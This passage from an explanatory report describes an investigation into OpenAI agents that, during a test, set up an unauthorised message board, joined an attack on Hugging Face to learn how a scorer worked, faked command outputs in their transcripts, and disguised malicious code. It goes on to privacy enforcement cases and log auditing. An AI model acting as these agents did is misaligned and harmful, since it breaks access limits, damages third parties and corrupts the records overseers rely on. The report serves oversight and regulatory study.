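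The seven agreed questions were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times.

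The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, as the test's designers estimate 30% to 40% of its tasks are. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answers they already had would have been enough.

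Hugging Face's own logs could have shown the break-in, but probably not this motive, which the investigators could identify only because OpenAI had kept the agents' written reasoning.

They also found that some of the evidence was false. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands that the agents had faked. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes they found were small experiments. They couldn't rule out more convincing ones, and their search missed some fakes they already knew about.

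To see how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. They could check this only because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

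OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine the company's safeguards, the full extent of the security failure or OpenAI's response. They could not test whether the main model would do the same again because OpenAI had deactivated it.

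Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes. For example, one didn't make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

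OpenAI had the right to redact the report and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators write that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. An inspector with legal powers wouldn't have that concern, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

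Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but that they said little about OpenAI's organisational failures, including what it knew and when. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the LessWrong forum called for an investigator with the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

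METR had itself proposed a more ambitious plan, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation, which could take weeks or months, would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes dealt with the cause.

California's attorney general opened an investigation of the attack, and the state sued OpenAI in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court can order the company to hand over internal messages, which would be the best evidence of when its managers learned about the message boards.

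### Two completed privacy cases

Privacy regulators have had legal powers over chatbots for longer than AI regulators, and some have finished their cases. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It relied largely on OpenAI's answers to its questions and on the information given to ChatGPT's users. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not explained this properly, had no age checks and had failed to notify the Garante of a March 2023 data breach.

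The Garante didn't need the model's weights for any of these findings. A court in Rome annulled the decision and its fine in March 2026.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated DeepSeek's app in early 2025. It could analyse the data the app sent from users' phones, as well as DeepSeek's policies and explanations. It found that the app had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The app had sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services for security and to improve the app, and it stopped sending prompts there on 10 April 2025.

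The data traffic was strong evidence because the commission didn't have to take it from the company's own records. But the commission could see only what left the phone, not what happened to the prompts on servers in China. It recommended that DeepSeek have the prompts deleted, which is hard to verify from Seoul. It imposed no fine for the transfers, and DeepSeek's app returned to Korean app stores later that month. No court is publicly known to have overturned the findings.

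### Records that the provider chose to keep

In all these cases, investigators depended to some extent on what the company had decided to record and hand over. At OpenAI, the first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. Agents that refused to take part would rarely appear in such a set, so investigators can't use it to work out how many refused. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set, from agents that had touched the message board for any reason. With these, Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

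Incident reports have the same weakness. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so a regulator that counts a high number against a company will reward lax monitoring. Some incidents become public only because someone outside the company uncovers them. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company hadn't disclosed.

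*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers, but employees can reveal only what they have seen.

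Inspectors can test a usage log for gaps by sending requests from ordinary accounts and later checking that they appear in it. If the provider has deleted 1% of entries at random, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 such requests will be missing.

A provider with something to hide would delete embarrassing entries rather than random ones, so the inspector's requests to the model should include some that would embarrass the company if the model answered them.

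Regulators can also check a provider's records against those of victims and business partners. Hugging Face published its own account of the attack, and the date it gave for cutting off the agents matched OpenAI's transcripts. If a provider gave a regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, the regulator could detect later changes to the logs, but not events that the provider never logged.

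### Keeping logs without watching users

An inspector can check more when a provider keeps more records, but those logs also describe people's private lives in detail. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports on a discussion among companies, academics and civil society groups about the data AI companies hold. This data can include prompts, conversations and the company's conclusions about a user. An AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages, browsing history and passwords.

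Governments already ask for this data. In a "reverse search", the police start with a prompt and ask the company who typed it. Abdalla describes an American case in which a suspect had shared some ChatGPT prompts with an undercover agent, and the government used them to seek the suspect's identity. The case is a good argument for allowing such searches because it concerned child safety and the request was narrow, but the same method could identify everyone who asked how to organise a protest.

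In China, inspection and surveillance are hard to separate. The Interim Measures forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information, but also require them to keep records and notify the authorities when they find a user breaking the law. An official who checks a log to see whether a filter blocks questions about separatism could also see who asked them.

Courts can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because news publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

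Companies can protect users by storing less data. As Abdalla notes, a government can obtain only what the company has kept, and usually needs a link between the data and a particular person. Encryption can also help, depending on how the company sets it up. But if the company can't read a conversation, an inspector can't get it from the company either, and a victim may have to prove the harm using their own copy.

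Inspectors rarely need to know who the users are. To estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, they could read 1,000 random conversations with the account details removed, though people often type their own names and addresses into a chat. Inspectors can answer many other questions with a count, such as the number of requests a filter blocked each day. A law could also bar them from passing conversations to the police without a separate court order.

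Providers could also keep different records for different lengths of time. Change logs and daily filter counts contain little personal information, so providers could keep them for years. They could delete ordinary conversations after a few weeks, except those relevant to a complaint or an incident. The drawback is that some problems take a long time to discover. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' records after 30 days, those from May would have been gone before the attack on Hugging Face began in July. Those agents were working on the company's own tests, not for customers, so the privacy argument for deleting such records quickly is weak.
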